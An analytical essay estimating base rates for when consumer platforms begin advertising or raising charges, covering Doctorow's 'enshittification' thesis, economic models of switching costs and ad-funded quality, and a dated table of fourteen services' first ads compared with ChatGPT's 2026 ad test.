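# Base rates for when consumer technology platforms start charging in ways that make the service worse

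## What counts as charging that makes a service worse

Many consumer internet services start out free, cheap or uncluttered, and some years later add advertisements, raise their fees or restrict what used to be free. ChatGPT, the AI chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, carried no advertising for just over three years. In February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began testing sponsored listings with American adults on the free version and the cheapest paid plan. Search engines, social networks and shopping sites had done much the same years earlier. Could someone with a dated list of those earlier cases have forecast that ChatGPT would show advertisements, and roughly when?

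The base rate depends on the list of cases. Two people compiling the list separately would need to produce much the same entries, and they won't if they use the main terms differently.

A platform connects groups who need each other, such as searchers and advertisers or riders and drivers, and sets the terms between them. Starting one is hard because, for example, a ride app is no use to riders without drivers, or to drivers without riders. The economist Belleflamme, in *“Enshittification”, Explained*, describes the usual solution, which is to attract one group with very generous terms, use it to draw in the other, and later shift value towards the group that brings in the revenue. This is why platforms offer free accounts and fares that do not cover the cost of the ride.

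People tend to stay on a platform once they have joined, partly because of the network effect, the gain each user gets from other people using the same service. Another reason is the switching cost, meaning what a user loses by moving to a rival, such as contacts, history, saved data and habits. Someone who wants to leave Facebook and still share a network with the same friends and family has to persuade them to leave too, and to agree on where to go.

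### Doctorow's account

Cory Doctorow, a Canadian novelist and internet activist, wrote the most widely read account of what follows the generous phase. He coined the word "enshittification" for it in late 2022, according to DCHP-3's *enshittification* (2025), an entry in a dictionary of Canadian English. Dan Sinker had already written about Facebook's "enshittening" in *Esquire* in 2018, according to Current Affairs' *Why the Internet is Turning to Shit*.

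Doctorow set out the full idea in *Tiktok's enshittification* (January 2023). In his account, a platform is good to its users until they find it hard to leave, then treats them worse to please its business customers (advertisers, sellers and publishers). Once those businesses also depend on it, the platform takes the value back from them for its shareholders, and then it dies.

One of the essay's examples is Amazon, which for years sold and shipped goods below cost and ran a search that tried to put the best match at the top. Customers paid for a year of shipping in advance and bought e-books they could not take elsewhere. Sellers followed the customers, and Amazon charged them low commissions. It later raised their fees and started an advertising programme in which sellers bid against one another for the top of the search results. In the essay's account of Facebook, the feed first showed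 friends' posts, and the company then added publishers' articles and cheap, closely targeted advertising. Eventually, publishers were paying to reach readers who had already chosen to follow them.

*No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (Doctorow, 2024) argues that managers always wanted to take more, and that so many services went this way at about the same time because four restraints on managers had weakened: rivals, regulators, tools such as ad blockers that let users defend themselves, and employees who could refuse the work. Digital services also make it easy to take more, because they can change prices and rankings from moment to moment and person by person. The economist Paul Krugman has since built on the idea in *The General Theory of Enshittification*.

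The American Dialect Society made "enshittification" its word of the year for 2023, and people now use the word loosely enough to apply it to supermarkets. Doctorow accepts this looser use in *An Excerpt from Enshittification*, the introduction to the 2025 book on the subject. The loose sense doesn't help with forecasting, because something has gotten worse everywhere. The strict sense makes two claims that could turn out false. The first is that a platform gives good terms to users, then to business customers, and finally serves itself. The second is that the platform then dies, which could be true even if the first is false, and vice versa.

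Doctorow's claim about order looks about half right. Belleflamme agrees that platforms favour different groups at different ages, but notes that the favour can swing back, as when ride-hailing apps cut drivers' bonuses and returned to wooing passengers. Belleflamme also describes how China's food-delivery companies, Meituan, Ele.me and JD.com, spent billions on discounts while merchants came under pressure and riders' pay fell. There the business side suffered while customers still enjoyed the offers, the reverse of Doctorow's sequence, and the cause was fierce competition rather than users' inability to leave. The order is therefore a tendency with known exceptions, which suggests that charges follow growth but doesn't settle which group pays first.

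The claim that platforms die has fared much worse. Doctorow's *Social Quitting* (2023) reported a mass exodus from Facebook and Twitter, gave no user figures for it, and ended with "RIP". Nearly four years later, Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026) reported that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used the apps of Meta, Facebook's owner, 3% more than a year before, and that revenue had risen 26% to $64.6 billion. That user total includes Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, so it could hide a decline in Facebook alone. Meta also recently lost users for the first time, according to 404 Media's *A16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn’t Real*, but the loss of 20 million was only about half of one per cent. Amazon (2026) announced quarterly sales of $201.9 billion, up 12%, and its highest operating margin ever. Its cloud-computing arm grew far faster than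 the company as a whole, so the record margin is weaker evidence about the shop than it appears, but neither Meta nor Amazon appears to be dying.

People who accept that these services got worse have made the same objection. MacManus, in *The Enshittocene*, remarks that Facebook and Twitter "refuse to die", and Karpf (2025) observes that worsening the experience is not costing the big companies anything. Platforms do sometimes lose their users, as SixDegrees, Friendster, MySpace and Bebo did. But MySpace lost to Facebook, which had made switching easier. Facebook offered MySpace users a tool that logged in to their old accounts, fetched their waiting messages and sent back their replies, so they could move without losing touch. Poor service alone probably would not have caused MySpace's collapse.

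Doctorow has changed his account of how platforms end up. In January 2024 he still wrote on his blog that they die (Pluralistic, 2024). By May, in his *Locus* column on weakened restraints, he wrote that they leave just enough value to keep everyone from going. In the 2025 book, as Washington Monthly (2025) summarises it, the platform finally becomes "a giant pile of shit" and keeps operating. The revised ending fits the evidence much better, but it is harder to test because it no longer predicts an event that can be dated.

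### Five kinds of event

A monetisation event is a single dated step in which a platform takes more money or attention from its users or from the businesses on it. Five kinds of event cover most platforms' histories.

The simplest is the first advertisement. A service with no paid placements starts to show them, as ChatGPT did.

Advertising can then grow, so the next kind of event is a rise in ad load or a fall in organic reach. Ad load is the amount of advertising per unit of use, such as ads per hour or the share of feed items that somebody paid for. Doctorow reported in a 2023 essay that 50% of the first five screens of an Amazon search for "cat bed" was advertisements. Organic reach is the share of an account's followers who see a post that nobody paid to promote. A platform can cut an account's organic reach and then charge the account to restore it. Doctorow, who had about 500,000 Twitter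 followers, saw the readership of his threads fall from hundreds of thousands to hundreds or perhaps thousands, and then paid $8 for a subscription in the hope of recovering those readers. His example illustrates the measure but is weak evidence of a trend, because it covers one account and there is no way to separate the effect of Twitter's changes from a loss of interest.

The third kind is a rise in take rate, the share of each sale or fare that the platform keeps, including compulsory fees. Doctorow's book puts Amazon's share at 45 to 51 cents of every dollar a seller earns, a figure from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a campaigning research group. Amazon replied in NPR's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025) that its selling fees are 15% or less in most categories and that the rest pays for optional services such as delivery and advertising. Both numbers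 can be accurate, because the dispute is over whether sellers can really do without the extras. *Washington Monthly*'s reviewer thinks Amazon in effect forces them to pay for a place in Prime. To date an event, the change in take rate matters more than its level, and either measure will show a rise if it is used consistently.

The remaining two kinds concern what users pay directly. A price rise is a higher charge for the same plan. A cut to the free tier, the version people can use without paying, means tighter limits or features that move behind a payment. In a borderline case, OpenAI lets free users of ChatGPT refuse advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day.

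### When charging does harm

A monetisation event degrades a service if it causes users or businesses a measurable loss that exceeds any benefit it brings them, so none of the five is bad by definition. A news archive is enough to date an event, but showing degradation requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. People who write about platforms often skip that comparison.

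A relevant advertisement can help the user. In OpenAI's example, a person looking up recipes sees an offer for a meal kit or grocery delivery. The ad helps if that person wanted the groceries and had not known about the shop. OpenAI says it found no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed the ads. This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI chose the measures and gave no figures for them, and low dismissal could mean that people scroll past the ads.

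Paid placement can also harm users without their noticing. NPR quotes Doctorow's claim, based on two studies, that the first result in an Amazon search costs 29% more on average than the best match, which is seventeen places down. Amazon rejects the book's whole account of the company, and the figure depends heavily on who decides which result is the best match. Still, this is the right kind of evidence because it concerns money lost by shoppers who may be content. A holdout group provides better evidence, because the company withholds a change from randomly chosen users and can measure its effect by comparing them with users who got it.

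A price rise can pay for a better service. If a subscription goes from $10 to $12 and the extra money buys something that subscribers value at $3 on average, the average subscriber is better off. Belleflamme argues more generally that tougher terms after a generous start can be acceptable as long as the total value of the platform keeps growing. But some subscribers would have preferred the old service at the old price, and the average doesn't show this.

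Whether a cheaper tier with ads makes a service worse depends on what each customer had before. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was bringing Go, an $8-a-month plan with more messages, image creation and memory than the free version, to the United States, and that both Go and the free version would soon show ads there. A free user who moves up to Go gets more for the money and would have seen ads anyway. But Go had been on sale without ads in other countries since the previous August, and a subscriber there would be worse off if ads were added to the same plan at the same price.

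Satisfaction surveys do not settle such cases. In 2026 Ruby Thelot, a professor at New York University, argued that enshittification is not real in an article for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in social media. According to 404 Media, his evidence included a survey of 30,886 customers in which satisfaction with social media rose 1% to 75 out of 100. 404 Media responded with other polls, including a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 52% of Americans said they spend too much time on social media and 35% said it stresses them. The satisfaction survey asked about things like loading speed and ease of navigation, so a person could rate Instagram highly on those and still wish to be rid of it. Neither kind of survey compares people who experienced a particular change with people who did not, so neither can show the effect of an extra advertisement.

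### Cases and dates

A reference class is the set of past cases that somebody judges similar enough to a new case to forecast it from. A base rate is how often, or how soon, an event happened within that class. If eight of ten comparable services showed advertisements within five years, the five-year base rate is 80%. The hard part is deciding which services are comparable. ChatGPT answers questions like a search engine but also sells monthly plans like a streaming service, and the base rates for those two groups may well differ.

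A case is censored if the event had not happened when observation ended, so that only a minimum waiting time is known. ChatGPT was a censored case on 8 February 2026, the day before its first advertisements, when all anyone knew was that the wait was longer than three years and two months. Leaving such cases out because they have no date to enter keeps only the services that did start charging, which makes the usual wait look shorter than it is. Statisticians avoid this with survival methods, which use the hazard, the chance that the event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet.

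Waiting times also need a start date and an end date, and there are several possible dates for each. Facebook was open to students from 2004 and dropped its requirement for a university address in 2006, so the choice of start date can change its wait by two years. The safest start is the first day people outside the company could use the service, with the public opening also noted if it came more than a year later. Measuring from the public opening could give a negative wait for a service that had already sold advertising to its early members.

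The finish date is the first day ordinary users in any country encountered the change, including in tests. For ChatGPT's advertisements, that was in February 2026, although OpenAI announced them in January and did not show them in Britain until August. Announcements do not count. Unity, which makes tools for video game developers, announced a new fee on games built with those tools, but developers protested and the plan failed. A list based on press releases would have counted that plan as a charge.

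## Why platforms are generous first and charge later

Dated histories can show how long services waited before charging, but not why some waited longer than others. Economists have studied this since the 1980s in markets such as bank accounts and printers with expensive ink, long before Doctorow named the pattern "enshittification". Their models show what a firm gets in return for its early losses, so we can work out what should make it start charging earlier or later.

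### The bargain and the rip-off

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) sets out the simplest version of the argument, in which two identical firms offer the same service to one customer in each of two years. Neither firm can commit in the first year to a price for the second, and the customer bears a switching cost if they change firms after the first year.

Suppose the service costs $10 a year to provide and the switching cost is $4. In year two, the rival can charge as little as $10, so switching would cost the customer at least $14. The customer's current firm can therefore charge just under $14 and make almost $4 in profit. Both firms know this in year one, so each will lose up to $4 to win the customer, and competition pushes the first price down to $6. In general, the price starts at cost minus the switching cost and ends at cost plus the switching cost.

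The discount matches the later gain because the firms compete for that gain. If switching cost $7 instead of $4, the prices would be $3 and then $17. If there were only an 80% chance that the customer would still want the service in year two, the expected gain would shrink to $3.20 and the first price would rise to $6.80. The first price would also be $6.80 if the firm needed money soon and valued next year's dollar at 80 cents.

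Switching costs can exist even without contacts or saved data. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1999 study by Shum of households' breakfast cereal purchases, which estimated the average cost of changing brands at $3.43, more than the price of any of the cereals. The estimate assumes shoppers think only about their current purchase, so the exact figure is doubtful, but it suggests that habit alone can keep people from switching.

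In the two-year example, the customer pays $20 in total, the same as with no switching cost, so the early bargain fully makes up for the later rip-off. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, warns that it usually does not work out so well, and one of the reasons is especially relevant to free services. With a switching cost of $12, the first price would have to be minus $2, and a firm that pays people to join attracts customers who will leave when the payments stop. Firms may spend the money on marketing instead, in which case customers never get the bargain that would have compensated them. Farrell and Klemperer also note that a firm can exploit locked-in customers with low quality as easily as with high prices. A service known for being free will probably find it easier to lower quality than to raise prices.

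Most platforms can't charge old and new users separately in the way the example assumes. A single price is a compromise between taking money from settled customers and attracting new ones. Klemperer describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which firms with more settled customers set higher prices because they gain more from doing so. Most models of this kind imply that switching costs raise prices overall, but there is some dispute about this. *Who Pays for Switching Costs?*, by Arie and Grieco, identifies another short-term effect that can push prices down.

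### Krugman's model

Krugman gets a similar pattern from network effects. In his small mathematical model, the firm keeps its price low at first to build up its customer base. It then raises the price all at once, to a level that stops the base from growing but doesn't drive customers away, so the firm stagnates but survives.

The model predicts a sudden jump in charges partly because it is so simple. Krugman expects that real firms may raise their charges gradually so that customers don't notice, although he was struck by how suddenly Uber became profitable. The first monetisation event is a good marker of when the service changed if charges jump, but if they rise gradually, it may be a tiny test that comes years before most of the harm.

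Quality is fixed in the model, so the firm can change only its price. Krugman says real firms could also cut quality or make people watch advertisements, but his equations don't cover those choices. This is a large gap, because most of the platforms in question charge their users nothing.

### When advertisers pay

*Platform competition in two-sided markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) gives the standard account of why one group of a platform's users pays nothing. A platform chooses how much to charge in total and how to split that charge between the groups it connects, and the split affects how many people join on each side.

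For example, suppose a service has 1 million users, each of whom costs $2 a month to serve and brings in $3 a month from advertisers. If it's free, it makes $1 million a month. A $1 monthly fee would double the profit on each user, so it would raise total profit only if fewer than half of them left. If users are very sensitive to price, the most profitable choice is to stay free forever. Here, the generous phase is the time before the ads, when the platform spends $2 a month on each user and collects nothing, perhaps because its audience is too small to interest advertisers.

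Ads, like fees, make users worse off. Someone who would pay $2 a month to remove the ads is as badly off seeing them as paying a $2 monthly fee. In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026) credit this idea to the Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms (2019) and describe each ad by two numbers, the revenue it earns and the annoyance it causes. A $2 fee takes $2 from the user and gives the platform $2, whereas an ad might annoy the user as much as losing $2 would and earn the platform 50 cents. Belleflamme makes the related point that when users pay nothing, a dominant platform's power shows up more as declining quality than as higher prices.

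### Why an ad-funded firm may invest less in quality

The simplest case that Ichihashi and colleagues work through has one product and one ad that annoys nobody. To put it in dollars, suppose people value the product at anything from nothing to $10 a month, spread evenly, and serving one more of them costs nothing. Without ads, the most profitable price is $5, and half of them join. If each user also brings in $4 a month from advertisers, each extra user is worth more, so the best price falls to $3 and 70% join.

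If the firm had no ads and improved the product so that everyone valued it 10% more, it would earn an extra 25 cents a month per potential user. That gain would fall to 21 cents with $4 of ad revenue per user, 10 cents with $8, and about 2 cents with $10, the point at which the product becomes free. The gain shrinks because improving a product makes money largely by persuading people to pay for it, and people need little persuading when the price is close to zero.

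Ichihashi and colleagues prove a more general version for a monopoly with many products, ads and plans. If the platform can show more ads, or each ad earns more, it chooses the same or lower quality. Services funded only by subscriptions choose the highest quality, followed by those with both subscriptions and ads, then those funded only by ads. The general version also includes another drawback of raising quality. A better free plan gives paying customers more reason to switch to it, so the platform has to make the paid plan cheaper to keep them.

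The result assumes that an ad earns the same whether it appears next to good or bad content. If better content holds people's attention and makes the ads beside it more valuable, higher ad revenue can lead to higher quality. The result also assumes that serving another user costs nothing. Ichihashi and colleagues give an example with a positive cost in which quality first rises with ad revenue and then falls. Even where quality falls, users as a group may gain because more people get the service. The paper therefore gives good reason to expect underinvestment in things like news articles and films, but weaker reason to expect it in services that cost a lot to run.

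### A model of advertising on AI assistants

AI assistants are the obvious case where both assumptions look wrong. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a company that offers plans with different prices, ad loads and answer quality. Higher quality means a better language model, more computation per answer or a larger message allowance, all of which cost the company money. In the main version, producing quality q costs βq²/2, where β is the cost of computing.

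Ji and colleagues model how much each user values quality, q, as a number θ spread evenly from 0 to 1. The ad load, α, also runs from 0 to 1. A user's benefit is θq(1 − δα) minus the price, where δ is the share of quality lost at the full ad load. Some of that loss could come from sponsored recommendations that suit the user less well, and some from users telling the assistant less about themselves. In an American survey, 27% of assistant users said they would be less willing to use personalisation if ads arrived. The company's ad revenue per user is λqα + r(α − α²/2), where λ sets how much more the ads earn when answers are better and r sets how much they earn regardless of quality.

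With δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2, r = 0.15 and β = 1, the values behind one of the paper's charts, the formulas sort users into four groups. The quarter who care least about quality see the full ad load and get nothing useful. The next 42% also see the full ad load but get a useful service. Another 18% see fewer ads the more they value quality, and the top 15% see none. If the company sold only subscriptions, the bottom half would get nothing useful, so ads extend useful service to another quarter of all users.

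People who never see an ad pay for some of this. The middle plans are worse than they would be without advertising, so users on the top plan are less tempted to move down and the company can charge them more. With the values above, the keenest user pays about 5% more for the same ad-free service than if the company had no ads. Everyone on a plan with reduced ads or no ads is worse off than under pure subscription.

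When ads spoil more of the quality, the company supplies less quality to some users and more to others. Suppose δ rises from 0.6 to 0.8. For a user with θ = 0.6, who sees the full ad load, quality falls from 0.28 to 0.24. For a user with θ = 0.4, it rises from 0.12 to 0.16, because the company can safely improve a plan that ads have made less likely to attract customers who would otherwise pay more. The quality left after the ads' damage still falls for that user, from 0.048 to 0.032. But the price falls from 0.0156 to 0.0064, which is more than the lost quality is worth to them, so they are better off. Among users with a reduced ad load, the company supplies less quality to those who see more than half the maximum. It supplies more to those who see less than half, because it cuts their ads enough to make up for the damage. Ad-free plans keep the same quality. A user who already pays nothing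 can't be compensated with a lower price, so a company that gives its free users a better language model when it introduces ads may still leave them worse off.

The biggest uncertainty is λ, which measures how much better answers raise the value of ads. If they don't raise it, the company has no reason to give the bottom half anything useful, and the gain in access disappears. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all report using conversations or generated answers to choose ads, which makes a positive λ plausible, but Ji and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove it. Their model also assumes a single company with no rivals that sets its plans once, so it can predict who will see ads but not when.

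### What brings charging forward or delays it

None of these models predicts when a platform will start charging, but in all of them the platform chooses between charging the users it has and recruiting more. Suppose a platform has 10 million settled users who would each accept a $4 charge this year, and the charge would deter all newcomers. Charging earns $40 million. If each newcomer would have brought $20 in later profit, charging is worthwhile only if the platform would otherwise have gained fewer than 2 million users, or 20% growth. The 20% is only an illustration, because in reality some newcomers would join anyway and some settled users would leave. But the threshold depends on the ratio of the charge to the profit from a newcomer, so anything that raises the charge settled users will accept, or lowers the profit from a newcomer, should lead the platform to charge sooner.

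**Slowing growth** should lead a platform to start charging sooner, since a platform that has already signed up most of its likely users has few newcomers to lose. Farrell and Klemperer likewise conclude that prices tend to be lower in faster-growing markets. In Krugman's model, however, growth stops because the price jumps, so a forecaster should use only growth figures from before the platform starts charging.

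**More expensive capital** does the same, because it makes later profits worth less today. If it cut the value of a newcomer from $20 to $14, the break-even growth rate would rise to 29%, and a platform growing at 25% would start to charge. There is some evidence for this one. Farrell and Klemperer cite Chevalier and Scharfstein (1996), who found that the supermarket chains with the tightest finances raised their prices relative to other chains during recessions. Campello and Fluck (2004) found that such effects were larger in industries with higher switching costs. Supermarkets are very different from social networks, but they face the same choice between money now and customers later.

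**A stock-market listing** could delay charging or hasten it, and none of the models above includes one. The cash it raises makes waiting easier, but having shareholders who see results every quarter could make managers less patient. A company might also start charging before it lists, to show investors some revenue, in which case the listing would be a sign of the charge but not its cause.

**Weak rivals** should lead platforms to charge sooner. In the two-year example, the rival's $10 offer kept the second price below $14. Without a rival, the firm could charge as much as the service was worth to the customer. Farrell and Klemperer doubt, though, that a monopolist would start with low prices, since its customers have nowhere else to go. Strong competition protects users better than it protects merchants and workers, as in China's food-delivery price war.

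**High cost per use** makes it more expensive to delay charging. A service that costs $1 a month per user costs $1.2 billion a year to provide to 100 million people, whereas one that costs almost nothing to run can stay free for a long time. Falling costs should therefore reduce the pressure to charge, but they might not keep ads away. In the model by Ji and colleagues, cheaper computing improves answers and reduces ads for users in the middle, but the group that sees the full ad load stays the same size. Total ad revenue can rise because ads next to better answers earn more.

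**A rich parent company** is likely to delay charging. In *Ecosystem Competition and Cross-Market Subsidization* (2026), users are worth more to a firm with neighbouring businesses, partly because it can steer them towards services with higher margins. The parent therefore gains more from each new user, and it can cover losses from its own profits. But a parent that already sells advertising has advertisers and sales staff, so it could introduce ads more quickly once it chose to. It is unclear whether that kind of parent would start charging later or sooner.

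An outsider can check some of these conditions in advance much more easily than others.

| Condition | Expected effect on charging | What is visible beforehand | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing growth | Earlier | User numbers from the company or outside trackers | How many of those users have settled in |
| Dearer capital | Earlier | Interest rates and funding rounds | How much cash a private company has left |
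| Stock-market listing | Unclear | The public filing | Preparations before the filing |
| Weak rivals | Earlier | Rivals' products and prices | How much users will bear before they leave |
| High cost per use | Earlier | Rough estimates from prices charged to developers | The company's real cost per user |
| Rich parent company | Later, unless the parent sells ads | Ownership and the parent's accounts | How long the parent will accept losses |

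## Years from launch to the first advertisement

In economic models, factors such as fast growth and cheap capital should delay charging, but the models don't estimate by how many years. Estimating that requires a list of services with the dates of their launch and first advertisement. Services should be selected without regard to advertising, because otherwise it would be easy to include those that introduced it quickly and overlook those that didn't.

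The table covers fourteen of the best-known services that people could use without paying and that passed 100 million monthly users. WhatsApp counts because its first year was free, although it used to charge $1 a year after that. The user threshold limits the table to successful platforms. A platform that was running out of money at 5 million users may have turned to ads much sooner, or closed.

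The figures in brackets are years since launch.

| Service | Launch | First ad seen by the public | Open to advertisers generally | Ads for most users | Users at the first ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | Sep 1998 | Early 2000 (1.4) | Oct 2000 (2.1) | 2000 | 3–18 million searches a day |
| LinkedIn | May 2003 | By 2008 (about 5 at most) | 2008 (about 5) | No clear date | Up to about 25 million members |
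| Facebook | Feb 2004 | Spring 2004 (0.2) | Nov 2007 (3.8) | Late 2004 | About 70,000 |
| YouTube | May 2005 | Early 2006 (0.8) | Nov 2008 (3.5) | Jul 2006 | No figure |
| Reddit | Jun 2005 | By 2009 (about 4 at most) | 2009 (about 4) | No clear date | No figure |
| Twitter | Jul 2006 | Apr 2008 in Japan (1.8), Apr 2010 elsewhere (3.7) | 2013 (about 7) | 2011 | 20–70 million in 2010 |
| WhatsApp | 2009 | Jun 2025 (about 16) | From Jun 2025 (about 16) | 2026 | Over 2 billion |
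| Pinterest | Mar 2010 | Oct 2013 (3.6) | Jan 2015 in the US (4.8) | No clear date | Not published |
| Instagram | Oct 2010 | Nov 2013 (3.1) | Sep 2015 (4.9) | 2015 | 150 million a month |
| Snapchat | Sep 2011 | Oct 2014 (3.1) | 2017 (about 6) | No clear date | About 70 million a day |
| Telegram | Aug 2013 | Autumn 2021 (8.2) | 2024 (about 11) | No clear date | Over 500 million a month |
| Discord | May 2015 | Spring 2024 (8.9) | No clear date | No clear date | About 200 million a month |
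| TikTok | Sep 2016, as Douyin | 2017 in China (about 1) | 2020 (3.8) | No clear date | Over 100 million |
| Threads | Jul 2023 | Jan 2025 (1.6) | Apr 2025 (1.8) | From Jan 2026 (2.6) | 300 million a month |

The median time from launch to the first ad is 3.1 years, with a range of a couple of months to about 16 years. Ten of the fourteen services had shown ads within four and a half years.

The LinkedIn and Reddit figures are the least certain. Both sites opened self-service advertising in the years shown but probably ran smaller ads earlier, so their figures are upper limits. If both had carried ads within their first year and a half, the median would drop to 1.7 years. TikTok's row starts with Douyin, the older, Chinese version of the app. Aneja (2023) also dates TikTok from 2016. Outside China, the app launched in September 2017 and tested ads in America in January 2019, 1.3 years later.

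### Which date counts

The date of Google's first ad is uncertain. Google's *Form 10-K for the fiscal year ended December 31, 2004*, its annual report to American regulators, puts its first advertising programme, Premium Sponsorships, in the first quarter of 2000. A sales team sold text ads that matched people's search terms, and advertisers paid each time an ad appeared. However, the press release reprinted in History of Information's *Google Launches AdWords* refers to the premium programme as "announced in August", and Search Engine Land's *Google AdWords Turns 15* (2015) gives August 2000 as the launch. Both dates could be right if Google sold the ads for some months before announcing them. I'd trust the filing, since a company has more reason to be careful with regulators than in a press release.

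Google was already selling ads when AdWords opened on 23 October 2000, the date often treated as the start of its advertising. InternetNews' *Google Launches Self-Service Ad Program* (2000) described AdWords that day as a second programme, alongside one that already placed sponsored links above the search results. AdWords was new in letting businesses set up their own ads online, for a minimum of $50. Google had begun testing this a few weeks earlier. According to Google (2005), the company showed a small share of users a link reading "see your ad here", and within half an hour a seller of live mail-order lobsters had an ad running.

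Google's wait was 1.4, 1.9 or 2.1 years from September 1998, when the company opened for business, depending on the date used for its first advertisement. The start date is also debatable. The site dropped its "beta" label on 21 September 1999 (Google, 2006), and counting from then cuts the 1.4-year wait to about five months.

The choice of date matters even more for Facebook. It launched at Harvard on 4 February 2004 (Bernhard and Clarida, 2014). By April, co-founder Eduardo Saverin was in New York offering advertisers a site with 70,000 users at 20 colleges, according to Digiday's *How Eduardo Saverin sold Facebook ads in 2004*. Digiday's *Inside Facebook's Earliest Ad Deals* reports that Saverin sold a few campaigns at about $5,000 each to clients including Dunkin' Donuts and Victoria's Secret. In June an outside firm, Y2M, took over most of the selling and brought in $2 million in 18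 months.

Facebook (2007) publicly announced a system called Facebook Ads much later, on 6 November 2007, when the site had 52 million users, according to Boulton (2007), in *Facebook Beckons to Businesses, Which Beckon to Users*. Relying on company announcements would give Facebook a wait of 3.8 years, nearly twenty times the real one.

News coverage can also mislead about when a platform first carried ads. In August 2006, Network Computing's *YouTube Dives Into Advertising* reported that YouTube had launched an advertising strategy of front-page video ads and sponsored channels, but it also mentioned that the site already sold banners, sponsorships and text ads. Streaming Media's *YouTube Keeps Growing but for How Long* traces the text ads to early 2006, and MediaPost reports that a Disney film campaign had recently put banners on every page where people watched videos. Most YouTube users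 had probably seen an ad before the official strategy existed.

Twitter introduced Promoted Tweets in April 2010. Virgin America, one of the invited advertisers, paid nothing for its first messages (Associated Press, 2010). These messages still count as ads here because the definition depends on what users see, not on what the company earns. Twitter's Japanese site, which it ran with a local partner, had carried banner ads since April 2008. Using the 2010 date for Twitter instead of the 2008 date would raise the median for all fourteen services from 3.1 to 3.4 years.

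Recent ad launches have been more gradual, so the choice of date matters for them too. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta began testing ads on Threads, its rival to Twitter, with a few advertisers on 24 January 2025. Meta opened them to all eligible advertisers that April and began showing them to users in every country in the week of 26 January 2026. The first and last dates are a year apart, and Threads was only two and a half years old by the last.

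WhatsApp also introduced ads in stages. Meta said in *Helping You Find More Channels and Businesses on WhatsApp* (2025) that the rollout would be slow and take several months. The Irish data protection regulator then said that there would be no ads in the European Union before 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp to hold off EU ads rollout until 2026 amid privacy discussions* (2025). The ads have since reached Europe, and WhatsApp says they are available globally, according to ITdaily's *WhatsApp ads reach Europe* (2026).

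The median wait for the fourteen services is 3.1 years when measured to the first ad and 4.9 years when measured to the date a service opened to advertisers generally. Either measure is valid if applied to every service. ChatGPT's first ad test came 3.2 years after launch, almost exactly the median for first ads. Comparing that test with other services' general openings would make ChatGPT seem early.

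Comparisons of first-year ad revenue also depend on which ads count as the first. Battelle Media's *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026) estimates that OpenAI will collect half a billion dollars in its first full year of advertising. That is about three times the $169 million Google collected in the year after AdWords opened, and more than six times the $80 million Facebook collected after it launched News Feed ads, both adjusted for inflation. But both sites had run ads before those launches. Y2M's $2 million is a closer match for OpenAI's first year, and using it makes OpenAI's lead look far larger.

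### Whether newer services wait less

In the table, newer services do not consistently start advertising sooner, though they might be expected to because the advertisers and the tools for selling to them already exist. The six services that launched between 1998 and 2006 took a median of 1.6 years to show their first advertisement, and the six that launched between 2009 and 2015 took a median of 5.9 years. The two launched since then, TikTok and Threads, took 1.0 and 1.6 years.

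Those last two waits are short partly because the table includes only services that had ads by December 2026. A service that launched in July 2023 can't have waited more than three and a half years, whereas one that launched in 2009 had time to wait 16. Newer services can look quick because those that take longer to introduce ads aren't in the table yet.

TikTok and Threads also belong to companies that already sold ads on other apps. It was unclear in theory whether such an owner would introduce ads sooner, and the evidence from Meta's apps is mixed. Threads had ads 1.6 years after launch, and Instagram had them about 1.6 years after Facebook agreed to buy it in April 2012, but WhatsApp went almost 11 years under the same owner before its first ad.

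A better explanation may be what people use the service for. The three slowest services in the table (WhatsApp, Discord and Telegram) are all mainly for messaging. An ad in a private conversation interrupts two people talking, while an ad in a feed takes the place of another post. When WhatsApp and Telegram introduced ads, they kept them out of private chats. WhatsApp put them in its Updates tab, where people follow channels and look at friends' disappearing photos, and Telegram put them in large public channels. This explanation was formed after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than one that predicted the pattern.

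### Users reached as the clock

The raw spread suggests that the number of users doesn't predict the first ad better than the number of years does, even though a platform with a small audience has little to offer advertisers. The longest wait in the table is about 80 times the shortest, but WhatsApp had nearly 30,000 times as many users at its first ad as Facebook did. This isn't quite a fair comparison, because user numbers grow by multiplying. A service that doubles every six months is 64 times as big after three years.

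Among these 14 services, time since launch predicts the first advertisement better than the number of users does, though not precisely. A forecast that ads would arrive within about five years would have been right for all six services launched from 1998 to 2006 and for five of the eight launched later. A forecast that ads would arrive before a service reached 100 million users would also have been right for all six older services, but of the newer ones only Pinterest clearly fits, and Snapchat was close to the threshold.

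Newer platforms have mostly had more users when they ran their first ad than older ones did. One reason may be that far more people are online, so 100 million users is no longer an unusually large audience. Another may be that companies found it easier to pay for growth with investors' money. Twitter had raised more than $100 million from investors by the time it introduced Promoted Tweets, according to MusicRow's *Sweet Tweets* (2010).

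User counts are harder to compare than dates. For April 2010, MusicRow cites comScore's figure of 20 million monthly Twitter users, while *Twitter Finally Unveils Promoted Tweets Ad Service* (Boulton, 2010) gives about 70 million users. Google's early records count searches instead of people.

Advertising can also affect the number of users. In 2004, advertisers told Y2M that they liked Facebook's Ivy League audience but wanted to reach students at places like Ohio State. Y2M gave Facebook a list of colleges to open next, based on what advertisers wanted, and emailed students to encourage them to ask for the site. By October, Facebook was at more than 400 colleges and had about 1.5 million visitors a month. It is unclear from Digiday's account how much of that growth would have happened anyway, but Facebook was already selling ads while it grew.

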